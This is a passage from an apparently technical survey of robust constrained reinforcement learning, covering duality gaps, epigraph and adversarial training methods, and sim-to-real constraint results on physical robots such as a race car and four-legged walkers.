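which sags below the straight line between its ends. A sliding line touches only the ends. At prices below 2.45, the Lagrangian is highest for the robot that never leaves, which is over budget. At prices above 2.45, it is highest for the robot that always tries to leave, which earns 16% less than the best robot within budget. No price selects the 42% policy.

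If training fully optimized the policy for each value of the multiplier, the policy would keep switching between these two extremes as the multiplier rose and fell, so the final policy would depend on when training stopped. A duality gap removes the usual reason to expect Lagrangian algorithms to succeed, although, as the paper notes, it doesn't prove that every such algorithm fails.

The gap here is small, with a Lagrangian value of 1.755 and a best reward of 1.727. The paper reports a gap of 21/22, but for a constraint that no policy can meet. In the cost version, that constraint corresponds to a budget of 1, but even the most cautious robot has a worst-case cost of 1.78. The paper's formulas still give a gap for constraints that the robot can meet.

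Choosing a policy at random at the start of each episode closes the gap. If the robot always tries to leave in 45% of episodes and never tries in the rest, its worst-case cost is 1.9 and its worst-case reward is 1.755. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, get strong duality by allowing this kind of randomization. The drawback for safety is that the policy of never trying to leave, which the robot follows in 55% of episodes, is over budget.

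Duality can fail even with known dynamics if the constraint limits the largest cost in an episode instead of the total. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly et al., 2026) proves this with another two-state problem. The largest cost isn't a weighted sum over the occupancy table, so the duality argument for ordinary CMDPs doesn't apply.

### Gradients that cancel

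Even when the right multiplier $\lambda$ exists and is given to the algorithm, training still has to find the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian by taking small steps along a gradient. In an ordinary CMDP, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost is itself a reward, so standard results rule out poor stopping points for tabular policies. In a robust CMDP, the gradient is the sum of two gradients computed under different dynamics, and these can cancel.

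*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno et al., 2024) gives an example with two possible dynamics and two actions. If the policy always takes the second action, shifting it slightly toward the first improves the objective under one of the dynamics and worsens the constraint under the other by the same amount. These effects cancel, so the total gradient is zero, even though always taking the first action would be better. After a small change to the example, every small step makes the policy worse.

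Such traps provably exist for every discount factor. The Lagrangian at the trap is worse than its best value by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is about 18.6, on a scale where a discounted return can't exceed 100.

### Searching for the highest reachable reward

Their alternative, the epigraph form, doesn't add the two gradients. It sets a target $y$ for the worst-case reward and asks whether any policy can reach it within the budget. Write $\underline{J}_r$ for a policy's worst-case reward and $\overline{J}_c$ for its worst-case cost. The problem becomes

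$$\max\ y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi\ \max\big\{\,y - \underline{J}_r(\pi),\ \ \overline{J}_c(\pi) - d\,\big\} \le 0.$$

The inner expression is the policy's largest shortfall, either in reward or against the budget. The algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, works as follows:

1. Set the target halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible.
2. Estimate both shortfalls for the current policy, and take a gradient step that reduces only the larger one. Repeat many times.
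3. If the largest shortfall is zero or less, the target is reachable, so raise it. Otherwise, lower it.
4. Return to step 1 until the range of possible targets is narrow enough.

For the robot beside the hazard, the targets 1 and 1.5 are reachable. At 1.75, the best policy falls short by 0.0065, so the next target is 1.625, halfway between 1.5 and 1.75. After ten targets, the remaining range is 0.002 wide and contains 1.727, the value that no penalty weight could select.

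Kitamura and colleagues tested EpiRC-PGS on small random problems with five constraints and ten random seeds. The tests covered three settings: a list of five possible dynamics, a set of all dynamics close to a nominal model, and a single known model. EpiRC-PGS found policies that met the constraints in all three. A Lagrangian method and a version of it that averaged its past policies each failed in at least one.

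The original paper also claimed that step 2 always finds the best policy for a given target, which gave the whole algorithm a guarantee. That claim was wrong, and an erratum withdraws it. The epigraph form is still correct, but the inner search can stop at a policy that isn't the best one. The algorithm may then treat a reachable target as unreachable, and end up with less reward than it could have achieved or no safe policy at all.

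*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with a problem that amounts to two rooms with a hazard between them. Under one set of dynamics, action A takes the robot to the first room, or keeps it there, at no cost. Action B does the same for the second room, except that moving there from the first room means crossing the hazard, which costs 1. Under the other dynamics, the rooms swap roles. A robot that always chooses B crosses the hazard at most once and has a worst-case cost of 0.505. A robot that always chooses A never crosses it and has a cost of 0.1, which comes from the episodes that start inside the hazard.

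Mixing these policies even slightly raises the worst-case cost. If a robot that usually chooses B occasionally chooses A, then under one of the two dynamics it goes back to the room it came from and has to cross again. A search that starts at "always B" therefore stays near it.

Descent works when each policy has only one worst-case dynamics model, which a designer can arrange by penalizing dynamics for differing from the nominal model. It also works with rectangular sets when the only goal is to minimize worst-case cost, but balancing that cost against worst-case reward makes the problem hard again.

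### Working on the policy directly

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) has no multiplier and no search over targets. It keeps a record of the best reward found so far by an acceptable policy. At each iteration, it estimates the current policy's worst-case reward and cost, then does one of three things:

- If the cost exceeds the budget by more than a tolerance, it updates the policy only to reduce cost.
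- If the cost is acceptable but the reward is well below the record, it updates the policy only to raise reward.
- If both are acceptable, it saves the policy and resets the record to that policy's reward.

If followed literally, the published pseudocode would stall in the last case, because it changes the record but not the policy. An implementation presumably also takes a step to raise reward in that case. CRPO, the method that RRPO extends, does this whenever the constraints hold.

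RRPO's guarantee includes an error term that more training can't remove. After $T$ iterations, the loss of reward and the violation are both at most about $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest total variation distance between any two dynamics in the set. For the robot beside the hazard, $c$ is 0.5. The guarantee is weakest for wide uncertainty sets, where a robust policy is most needed. An earlier version of the paper left out the $c$ term, which was added after comments from reviewers and other researchers.

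The experiments are small but include some continuous control. On a 4 by 6 grid, RRPO learned a long safe route, while CRPO learned a short one that was dangerous on slippery ground. In a task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO had a much lower cost than CRPO when gravity was 20% stronger. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO got more reward than a robust Lagrangian method while staying within the limit.

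### A faster rate and what it assumes

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, also remove the search over targets. They write the objective as a quantity $J_0$ to minimize, such as lost reward, and solve

$$\min_\pi\ \max\left\{\frac{\overline{J}_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\ \ \overline{J}_c(\pi) - d\right\}.$$

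Here $\lambda$ is a large constant that divides the objective, so any sizeable violation is the larger term and the next update reduces it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $J_0$ is at most 100. If $\lambda = 200$, the first term is at most 0.5, so the best policy for this problem exceeds the budget by at most 0.5. The algorithm, RNPG, also limits how far each update moves the policy.

Iteration complexity is the number of updates an algorithm needs to get within an error $\epsilon$ of the best policy. Halving the error takes four times as many updates if this number grows as $\epsilon^{-2}$, and sixteen times as many if it grows as $\epsilon^{-4}$.

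| Method | Updates needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| EpiRC-PGS | $\epsilon^{-4}$ (withdrawn) | Accurate worst-case estimates; any state can be the first |
| RRPO | $\epsilon^{-2}$, up to an error proportional to $c$ | Accurate worst-case estimates; every policy reaches every state under its worst dynamics |
| RNPG, known slack | $\epsilon^{-2}$, with no violation | The best policy has known slack; dynamics very close to nominal; one policy is best from every state |
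| RNPG, unknown slack | $\epsilon^{-4}$, with a violation of up to $\epsilon$ | The same, without the slack |

RNPG makes the severe assumption that no transition is more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as in the nominal model. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that allows an increase of about 1%. If the designer's best estimate of the risk of slipping is 0.125 per step, the uncertainty set can't include a risk of 0.127. The number of updates also includes a factor of at least $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is 100 million for the same $\gamma$. Ganguly and colleagues didn't enforce the limit on transition probabilities in their experiments, and the algorithm still performed well.

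The faster rate assumes slack, but the best policy tends to use its whole budget. For rectangular sets in which any state can be the first, worst-case reward has no poor local optimum, so a best policy with slack would still be best without the constraint. In those problems, the faster rate therefore applies only when the budget doesn't affect which policy is best.

The main tests used a random problem with 15 states and 20 actions, and a six-state problem in which a swimmer faces more danger farther along a river. RNPG met the constraint on both, while EpiRC-PGS failed to meet it on the river problem. Over four small problems, RNPG took 49 to 177 seconds, and EpiRC-PGS took about two to six times as long. All these runs used $\lambda = 50$, and the policies did better than the theory guarantees. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value guarantees only that the violation is at most 2, which is most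 of a discounted budget of 2.5.

### How hard the problem is in general

The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues also proves that no algorithm can solve every such problem quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle. The task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_5$ is true".

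Kitamura and colleagues turn each clause into a simulator. The robot picks one of the clause's three variables, moves to the state for that variable, and answers "true" or "false" there. If the answer doesn't satisfy the clause, the robot incurs a cost at every later step. A policy that depends only on the current state has to answer for each variable in the same way in every simulator, so it can avoid all cost only if the puzzle has a solution. Otherwise, every such policy has a cost of at least $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$ in some simulator, or about 48.5 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Even deciding whether any such policy keeps its discounted cost within 2.5 in every simulator on a list is therefore NP-hard.

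A similar construction extends the result to robust CMDPs with rectangular sets. It uses a separate cost constraint for each clause, so it doesn't settle whether a rectangular problem with a single cost constraint is hard. It also doesn't show that typical robot tasks have the same structure as the logic problems used in the proof. The robust Lagrangian training of Mankowitz and colleagues reduced the overshoot even though it had none of these guarantees.

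Memory would also make the constructed problems easy, because a robot that remembered which clause it had seen could give the right answer for it. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* gives a guarantee for policies that use more than the current state, and it works from samples instead of assuming exact worst-case estimates. But it requires policies to satisfy a condition at every step that is stricter than a limit on expected cost, which can rule out some high-reward policies. The smallest number of samples that any algorithm would need is still unknown.

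## What does training against an adversary add?

Worst-case training has to find the dynamics that most harm the current policy, but searching for them exactly is slow or infeasible in large problems. Adversarial training replaces the search with a second learner, the adversary, which is usually another neural network. While the policy learns to earn reward within its budget, the adversary learns to disturb the next states, the actions or the forces on the robot to do as much harm as possible within a fixed limit. The two take turns updating, so the adversary adapts as the policy changes.

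Training against a learned adversary gives a weaker guarantee than an exact search, which finds the highest cost in the uncertainty set. The adversary finds only the worst disturbance it has come across so far. Suppose the cost budget is 25 and the adversary raises a policy's cost return to 24, but a better adversary would raise it to 40. Training would accept this policy even though it breaks the robust constraint.

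### An adversary that picks the next state

In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) set out to improve the method of Russel and colleagues. That method sorts the possible next states by estimated future reward or cost, then shifts as much probability towards the worst one as the uncertainty set allows. Suppose a robot reaches clear floor with probability 0.9 and a hazard with probability 0.1. If the absolute changes in probability may add up to 0.4, the worst case is 0.7 for clear floor and 0.3 for the hazard.

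Bossens raised three objections. The search targets either the reward or the cost, but not the combination that the policy is trained on. The policy also faces the worst case from the first episode, before it can do the task. Finally, one bad estimate can distort the whole simulator. If the network briefly rates a harmless state as the worst, transitions to it become more likely from every state that can reach it, and the dynamics change abruptly again when the estimate recovers.

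One of Bossens's two remedies keeps the exact search but aims it at the whole Lagrangian. For each state and action, it picks the next-state probabilities $p$ that minimize

$$\sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big(V_r(s') - \lambda V_c(s')\big),$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the expected future reward and cost, and $p$ must stay within a distance $\alpha$ of the nominal model. The other remedy also replaces the search with an adversary network, which takes in a state and an action and outputs next-state probabilities:

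1. Train the adversary to reproduce the nominal model, so that the policy starts with ordinary dynamics.
2. Run an episode in which the policy picks the actions and the adversary draws the next states.
3. Update the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and adjust $\lambda$ by comparing the cost with the budget.
4. Update the adversary to make next states with a low $V_r - \lambda V_c$ more likely, with a penalty for straying more than $\alpha$ from the nominal model.

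The penalty's gradient uses randomly chosen states and actions. If it used only states from the episode, the adversary could reduce its penalty by steering the robot to states where the adversary happened to match the nominal model, while breaking the limit elsewhere.

Bossens tested the methods on a stock-ordering problem with a purchasing limit and on two 5-by-5 grids in which some cells incur a cost. The tests changed customer demand or disturbed the robot's moves. The table gives penalized returns, averaged over 20 training runs, with a penalty of 500 per unit of overshoot.

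| Test | Learned adversary | Exact search on Lagrangian | Exact search on reward | Exact search on cost | Nominal model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, changed demand | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
| Grid 1, failed moves | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| Grid 1, shifted moves | −72 | −274 | −4,751 | −735 | −124 |
| Grid 2, failed moves | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
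| Grid 2, failed moves in harmful directions | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

The learned adversary came first or second in every test. On the first grid, even ordinary constrained training beat all three exact searches, whose results oscillated during training and whose policies never found a route to the goal. The score of −200 is what a robot would get if it wandered safely for all 200 steps and lost 1 point per step. On the second grid, the exact search on cost did best because, according to Bossens, avoiding cost was harder there than finding the goal.

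No method was safe in the last test. If each step loses 1 point, the task can take away at most 100 points, so even the best method had an average overshoot of at least 2.3, compared with a budget of only about 0.6 without discounting. Training allowed the probabilities to change by at most 0.085 in total, but the test sent half of all moves to the wrong cell, a change of 1.0.

### Which return should the adversary attack?

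Training against an adversary that attacks only the reward may not keep a policy within its cost limit. In experiments by Mankowitz and colleagues, making only the reward robust hardly reduced the overshoot. On Bossens's first grid, the exact search on reward has the worst average scores of any robust method, but the standard errors of its two averages are almost as large as the averages themselves, so a few bad training runs may explain them.

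Attacking the Lagrangian works only if $\lambda$ is high enough. Suppose that at each step an adversary can either spin the robot's wheels, which reduces the reward by 2, or push the robot into a hazard, which adds 1 to the cost. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a push lowers the Lagrangian by only 0.5, so the adversary always spins the wheels. The cost stays low, $\lambda$ falls, and the policy never trains against a push. The adversary would start pushing only if $\lambda$ rose above 2.

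Ganguly and colleagues proposed the fixed penalty on overshoot for this problem as part of an algorithm with an explicit adversary. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may block an aggressive merge or speed up when the car hesitates. The algorithm learns the dynamics from data and uses optimistic estimates to choose the policy and pessimistic ones to choose the adversary. They prove that the average violation per episode tends to zero, without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. However, this result counts only violations against the adversary the algorithm chose. The bound on lost reward also includes a factor $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $C$ is greater than 1. With $C = 2$ and 20 steps, that factor is about a million.

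Another solution is to train the adversary on safety alone. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) uses a game of this kind to find the states from which a policy can stay safe under any allowed disturbance, and then maximizes reward within those states. On classic control tasks, its policies had no violations under the learned worst-case disturbances, while the comparison methods had many. Without the adversary, its policies performed about as well as the others.

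A single adversary can also threaten both goals if the method doesn't add them up. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an action as roughly the smaller of two numbers: the reward still to come and the smallest safety margin ahead, such as the distance to a hazard. A large reward therefore can't compensate for a low margin, as it could if the two were added. The designer has to scale the margin to be comparable with the reward. Rao and colleagues report almost no violations on simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances. Like the 2023 method, theirs aims to avoid unsafe states entirely instead of keeping within a budget.

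### Altering the record instead of the robot

When training takes place on a real machine, an adversary's disturbances can cause damage. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by letting the robot act undisturbed and altering only the recorded data. Its uncertainty set contains all dynamics within a certain optimal transport cost of the nominal model. This cost generalizes the Wasserstein distance by letting the designer choose how to measure each move of probability mass.

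They prove that the worst dynamics in this set are equivalent to shifting each sampled next state, with a limit on the average shift. A network that moves states can therefore replace a search over probability distributions. In their experiments, the shift is a percentage of the change that the robot recorded in each state variable:

$$\tilde s' = s + (s' - s)(1 + \delta).$$

If the robot moved 4 cm towards a hazard and $\delta = 0.02$, the altered record has it moving 4.08 cm. Training works as follows:

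1. Run the current policy in a single environment and store each step.
2. Train one network to choose the shifts that most reduce estimated future reward, and another to choose those that most increase estimated future cost. The typical shift is 2%, and the maximum is 4%.
3. Train the reward and cost estimates as if each stored step had ended in the shifted state.
4. Update the policy using these pessimistic estimates and any constrained algorithm.

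Each estimate builds on the estimates for later states, so small shifts add up along the robot's path. Reward and cost have separate networks, so attacking one doesn't weaken an attack on the other.

### Weighting random models without a game

RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), Queeney and Benosman's method for giving extra weight to bad outcomes, alters recorded steps in a similar way but has no adversary to train. For each step, it draws five random shifts of up to 20% in either direction and estimates the future cost from each resulting state. It then averages the estimates with fixed weights of about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from the highest cost to the lowest.

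If the five estimates are 20, 12, 8, 6 and 4, the ordinary average is 10 and the worst case is 20. RAMU uses about 14. For reward, RAMU gives the largest weight to the lowest estimate.

The weights come from a risk measure, a rule for summarizing an uncertain cost as one number. Queeney and Benosman prove that using this measure is equivalent to facing an adversary that can change how probable each model is at every state and action, within limits set by the measure. RAMU gets this protection by sorting five numbers, so it doesn't need to train an adversary. But the guarantee applies to a weighted average over models, so the policy can exceed its budget in an individual model.

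### Adversaries that disturb the actions

An adversary can also interfere with the commands sent to the motors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions. If the policy picks action $a$ and the adversary picks $\bar a$, the robot carries out

$$\text{replacement: } \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \\ \bar a & \text{with probability } \alpha \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{blending: } (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a.$$

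Suppose the policy commands full power forwards (1), the adversary commands full power backwards (−1), and $\alpha = 0.1$. With replacement, the robot runs at 1 on nine steps out of ten and at −1 on the tenth, while with blending it runs at 0.8 on every step. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as the effect of extra weight. The designer chooses only $\alpha$, which implicitly defines an uncertainty set.

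The experiments tested policies for simulated robots with altered masses and random actions. In most tasks, policies trained with either the blending or the replacement version of the adversary earned more reward than ordinarily trained ones, even without disturbances. Blending kept most of its benefit when the adversary was used only in the updates, but replacement needed the adversary to intervene during data collection too.

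These experiments had no cost budget. Queeney and colleagues added one and trained a replacement adversary to maximize cost. They compared this approach with the other methods on the five tasks used to test domain randomization. The tests changed the length of the cart's pole by up to 25%, the length of the walker's torso by up to two thirds, and the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to half.

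| Training | Policies within budget in the tests | Reward relative to ordinary training | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversary replaces 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary replaces 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

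All four robust methods kept a larger share of policies within budget than domain randomization did (76%), although domain randomization had trained on some of the altered simulators. The stronger action adversary was about as safe as optimal transport perturbations, but its policies earned 5% less reward than ordinary ones. It worked especially well on the four-legged robot, where its test cost was close to zero. During training on that robot, however, it caused more cost than any other method, because the robot carried out the harmful actions.

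Optimal transport perturbations also improved safety with a Lagrangian algorithm, raising the share of policies within budget from 62% to 92%. Policies trained with them earned more reward on average in the tests than ordinarily trained policies, but less in the unaltered simulator on most tasks. When Queeney and Benosman increased the average size of RAMU's shifts from 5% to 20% on two tasks, safety similarly improved but reward fell.

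Other work on action disturbances often leaves out the budget. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) reduces the data needed for the replacement version, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a bounded error to each action, but both protect only reward. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) include constraints without needing an adversary. They use entropy regularization, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, and found that it favors states from which many actions remain safe, so the policy can better tolerate noise in its actions.

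### Unstable training and unfamiliar disturbances

Training two networks against each other can fail even when a good robust policy exists. In a pole-balancing task, Tessler and colleagues found that replacement performed worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task. Blending was more sensitive to its settings, and small changes could greatly alter the results. Updating the adversary more often than the policy also reduced performance.

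One possible cause is that an adversary learns mainly from the places the policy visits. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on either side. Once the adversary learns to make the left side slippery, the robot moves to the right, where the adversary has had little practice. If the adversary's network then adapts to the right side and forgets the left, the robot may switch back, and the cycle can repeat. This can still happen with Bossens's gradual start. Rao and colleagues address a related problem, in which a small change in the estimated values can abruptly change the policy. They update the safety estimate faster than the combined value and prove that training converges in problems with finitely many states and actions, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

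Protection also depends on which disturbances the adversary can produce. An action adversary that controls only a robot's wheels can't imitate a gust of wind from the side.

Most policies trained with optimal transport perturbations stayed within budget, even though the test machines differed from the training machine by much more than 4%. Small shifts can therefore make a policy cautious enough to handle larger changes. But they can also be too small to reveal a hazard. For example, the braking robot stops 5 cm short of a hazard when the friction coefficient is 0.8. If every step moves it 4% farther and takes off 4% less speed than recorded, it needs only about 2 cm more to stop. It still incurs no cost, so training doesn't push it to brake earlier. On the floor with a coefficient of 0.6, it needs 8.5 cm more and ends up inside the hazard. Training would need shifts of about 14% to reproduce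 that stopping distance.

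## What has happened when constrained policies moved to real robots?

Most of the violations described so far happened in simulation, where a second simulator stood in for the real robot. Physical trials are rarer, and few compare a policy's cost in simulation with its cost on the robot. The most direct comparison comes from SPiDR, the method that adds a penalty to the cost wherever randomized simulators give different results.

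### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues had a remote-controlled car drive to a target in an arena with three obstacles. The safety cost was 1 for each step outside the arena and the car's kinetic energy for each step in contact with an obstacle, so doubling the collision speed quadrupled the cost per step. A motion-capture system tracked the car, and the obstacles and target stayed in the same places, so the trials tested errors in the simulated physics with little interference from poor sensors or new layouts.

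Each policy was trained only in simulation and then drove the real car five times. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the cost budget in simulation but went far over it on the car. SPiDR's policies stayed within budget in both settings. As and colleagues published the costs as charts, without a table of values.

SPiDR also did better at the task. The car earns reward for getting closer to the target and a bonus for being near it. The policies trained with domain randomization drove fast and often overshot the target, which lost them some reward. SPiDR's policies drove more slowly and avoided overshooting. This caution would probably have wasted time on a car that behaved exactly like the simulated one, but it improved both safety and reward on the real car.

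As and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, training with stricter budgets of 7.5 and 0. This lowered the cost on the real car, but not enough to satisfy the constraint. With a budget of 0, the Lagrangian method failed to find a policy that met the budget even in training. A budget can't go below zero, so tightening it can't compensate if the gap between simulator and robot is too large.

The second robot was a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged machine that had to follow commands to walk and turn. Each time step had a cost of 1 if any joint was in the outermost 25% of its range. Extreme joint movements can make the legs hit each other, which can cause a fall or damage the robot. Each policy had ten trials, and all policies received the same sequences of commands.

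Domain randomization again met the budget only in simulation, as it had on the car, while SPiDR also met it on the robot. The safety result also held when As and colleagues replaced the main training algorithm with PPO. Both methods lost about the same amount of reward when moved to hardware, so reward alone would not have shown that domain randomization was breaking its constraint.

RAMU, the method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, followed the commands in 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed all of its trials without falling. However, RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in a single simulator. As and colleagues suspect that it failed because it lacked domain randomization, and they suggest combining RAMU with it. Because the robot usually fell, the trials provide little evidence of how well RAMU would protect a constraint on a robot that could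 already walk.

As and colleagues tuned the weight of SPiDR's penalty on the real robots, testing values of 45, 55, 60 and 65 on the car. The trials therefore don't show that a designer could have picked a suitable weight from simulation alone.

### Walking with eleven constraints

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking policies with three reward terms and 11 constraints. The constraints limited joint angles, speeds and torques, contact between the body and the ground, the timing of steps, and several other features of the gait. They ran the policies on two four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah.

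Their training method leaves slack on purpose. For each constraint $k$, it adds a term to the objective,

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\big(d_k - J_{c,k}\big),$$

which falls without limit as the cost return approaches the budget. A Lagrange multiplier can drop to zero once a policy is within budget, but this barrier keeps pushing the policy away from the limit. The setting $t$ controls how close the policy gets. With a limit of 0.025 on joint angles, the simulated cost was 0.004 at $t = 10$, 0.015 at $t = 100$ and 0.023 at $t = 1000$.

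Training also randomized ground friction, motor friction, sensor noise, control delays and other properties. The policy on the robot learned to use a memory of its sensor readings to estimate conditions such as friction and the shape of the ground.

Kim and colleagues then recorded about 25 minutes of data from Raibo on a hiking route and a campus route. Each cost in the table is the share of joint readings outside the allowed range.

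| Constraint | Limit | Cost in simulation | Cost on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three costs stayed well within the limit. Two were lower on the robot than in simulation, and the third, torque, rose but had the most room below the limit. The simulated terrain may have been harder than the outdoor routes, so the lower costs don't necessarily mean that the simulator overestimated the danger.

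These numbers aren't comparable with the Go1's because Raibo's cost is an average over its 12 joints, while the Go1's cost is 1 if any joint is out of range. A joint-angle cost of 0.007 on Raibo could mean that at least one joint was out of range in as many as 8.4% of steps.

Kim and colleagues checked only the three of their 11 constraints that the robot's sensors could measure directly. These did not include the limit on body contact, the one most like a collision constraint. As and colleagues criticize earlier work of this kind for using constraints mainly to shape the gait and for checking them mostly in simulation. That criticism is fair for the other eight constraints, but Raibo's joint data are among the clearest published evidence that a constraint can still hold on hardware. The data come from one training method, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from slack rather than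 from memory or randomization.

### A stage between simulation and reality

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, added an intermediate stage of training for a robot that crosses furnished rooms using a camera. A single collision makes a run unsafe. The method works as follows:

1. In the first simulator, train one policy to reach the target and a backup policy to keep away from obstacles, using 500 randomly furnished rooms.
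2. Train a third network, the safety critic, to estimate how close the robot will come to an obstacle after a proposed action, even if the backup policy takes over.
3. In the intermediate stage, called Lab, fine-tune the first policy in 1,000 more realistic rooms. Whenever the safety critic predicts too little clearance, the backup policy takes control. This override is called a shield.
4. Calculate a lower limit on the safety rate in new rooms, then use the policies and the shield on the robot.

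The safety critic learns from distances, so it can learn from near misses, while two of the comparison methods learned only from whether a collision happened. Across five versions of Lab, Hsu and colleagues' method had 4% to 77% fewer safety violations during training than earlier safe methods.

The guarantee in step 4 applies to a set of policies, one of which the robot draws at random for each run. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of policies before Lab training and $P$ the distribution afterwards. If $N$ is the number of Lab rooms, the basic form of the guarantee is

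$$\text{safety in new rooms} \;\ge\; \text{safety in Lab rooms} - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The KL term, a divergence between distributions, grows as Lab training moves the policies away from their starting point. The guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$, and *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* uses $\delta = 0.01$. Even if Lab training left the policies unchanged, the subtracted term would be about 20 percentage points with 100 rooms and 7 with 1,000. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of the bound.

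Researchers tested three methods on a Ghost Spirit, a four-legged robot, running each method three times in each of ten rooms of a university building. SQRL is one of the methods whose critic learns only from collisions.

| Method | Guaranteed safety | Safety in new simulated rooms | Safety in real rooms | Reached the target in real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded policies with Lab training | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% | 76.7% |
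| SQRL | none | 71.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Lab training without a shield | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

The shielded robot collided in four of its 30 runs. In three others, all in the same room, it stayed safe but never reached the target, because the backup policy kept steering it away from the middle of the room. With a less cautious threshold, it reached the target in that room. The right threshold therefore depended on the room, and the robot had no way to adjust it.

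SQRL collided in ten runs. If the two methods were equally safe and the runs were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The advantage over the unshielded policies, which collided 17 times, is much clearer.

Lab was a simulator, since the guarantee needs several hundred rooms and a university group could not easily build that many. Hsu and colleagues filled it with realistic furniture, fitted its dynamics to measurements of the real robot, and chose real rooms of similar difficulty. The guarantee assumes that the real environments come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, so it covers a new arrangement of furniture but not a slippery floor that was missing from Lab.

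### What goes wrong on the machine

Few studies isolate the physical cause of a violation, but *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) measures the same limits in simulation and on hardware. A learned policy broke the robot's limits 10.04 times per second on hardware, compared with 3.14 in simulation. Most of the hardware violations involved torque limits, so the real motors had to work beyond their rating more often than the simulated ones.

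The same study adds a filter that adjusts the policy's commands to keep the joints within their limits. It does this by solving a small optimization problem at each control step. The filter removed every violation in simulation, but some violations of the joint-speed limits remained on the robot. This may be because a controller can cap the torque it commands, but the joint's speed also depends on how the motor responds and on forces from the ground.

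Even very short delays can cause trouble. Menlo's *reinforcement learning policy deployment*, a set of engineering notes from a robot maker, describes a walking robot whose motors sometimes reported their states late and out of order. A new hip reading combined with an old knee reading, for example, could show a pose that the leg was never in. The policy responded to these errors as if they were real movements and overcorrected, which made the legs oscillate. Menlo fixed this by reading the motors at the intended rate and waiting for the replies to arrive in the expected order.

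Menlo simulated delays of about 0.4 to 2 milliseconds before the hardware tests. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels only 4 mm in 2 milliseconds, which would hardly affect its stopping point. The danger in Menlo's case came from feedback, since each wrong correction disturbed the leg and led to further corrections. A simulator that delays every reading equally would not reproduce this problem.

The race car's training simulator left out tyre forces, so contact with the ground is a likely cause of the car's constraint violations. But the simulator also simplified the motors, and the trials don't separate the two effects.

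Fitting the simulator to the robot reduces some of these errors. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) measured the gap between simulated and real motion on Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, and chose simulator parameters to reduce it. With the resulting policy, Spot ran at 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller. But fitting parameters can't correct for an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as messages arriving in the wrong order.

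Wear is harder to study because it takes longer to develop. Kim and colleagues' 25 minutes of data can't show whether the same policy would stay within its limits after months of use had loosened the joints. Testing that would require running a fixed policy on a robot as it ages, or on several robots with different amounts of wear.

### What hardware trials measure

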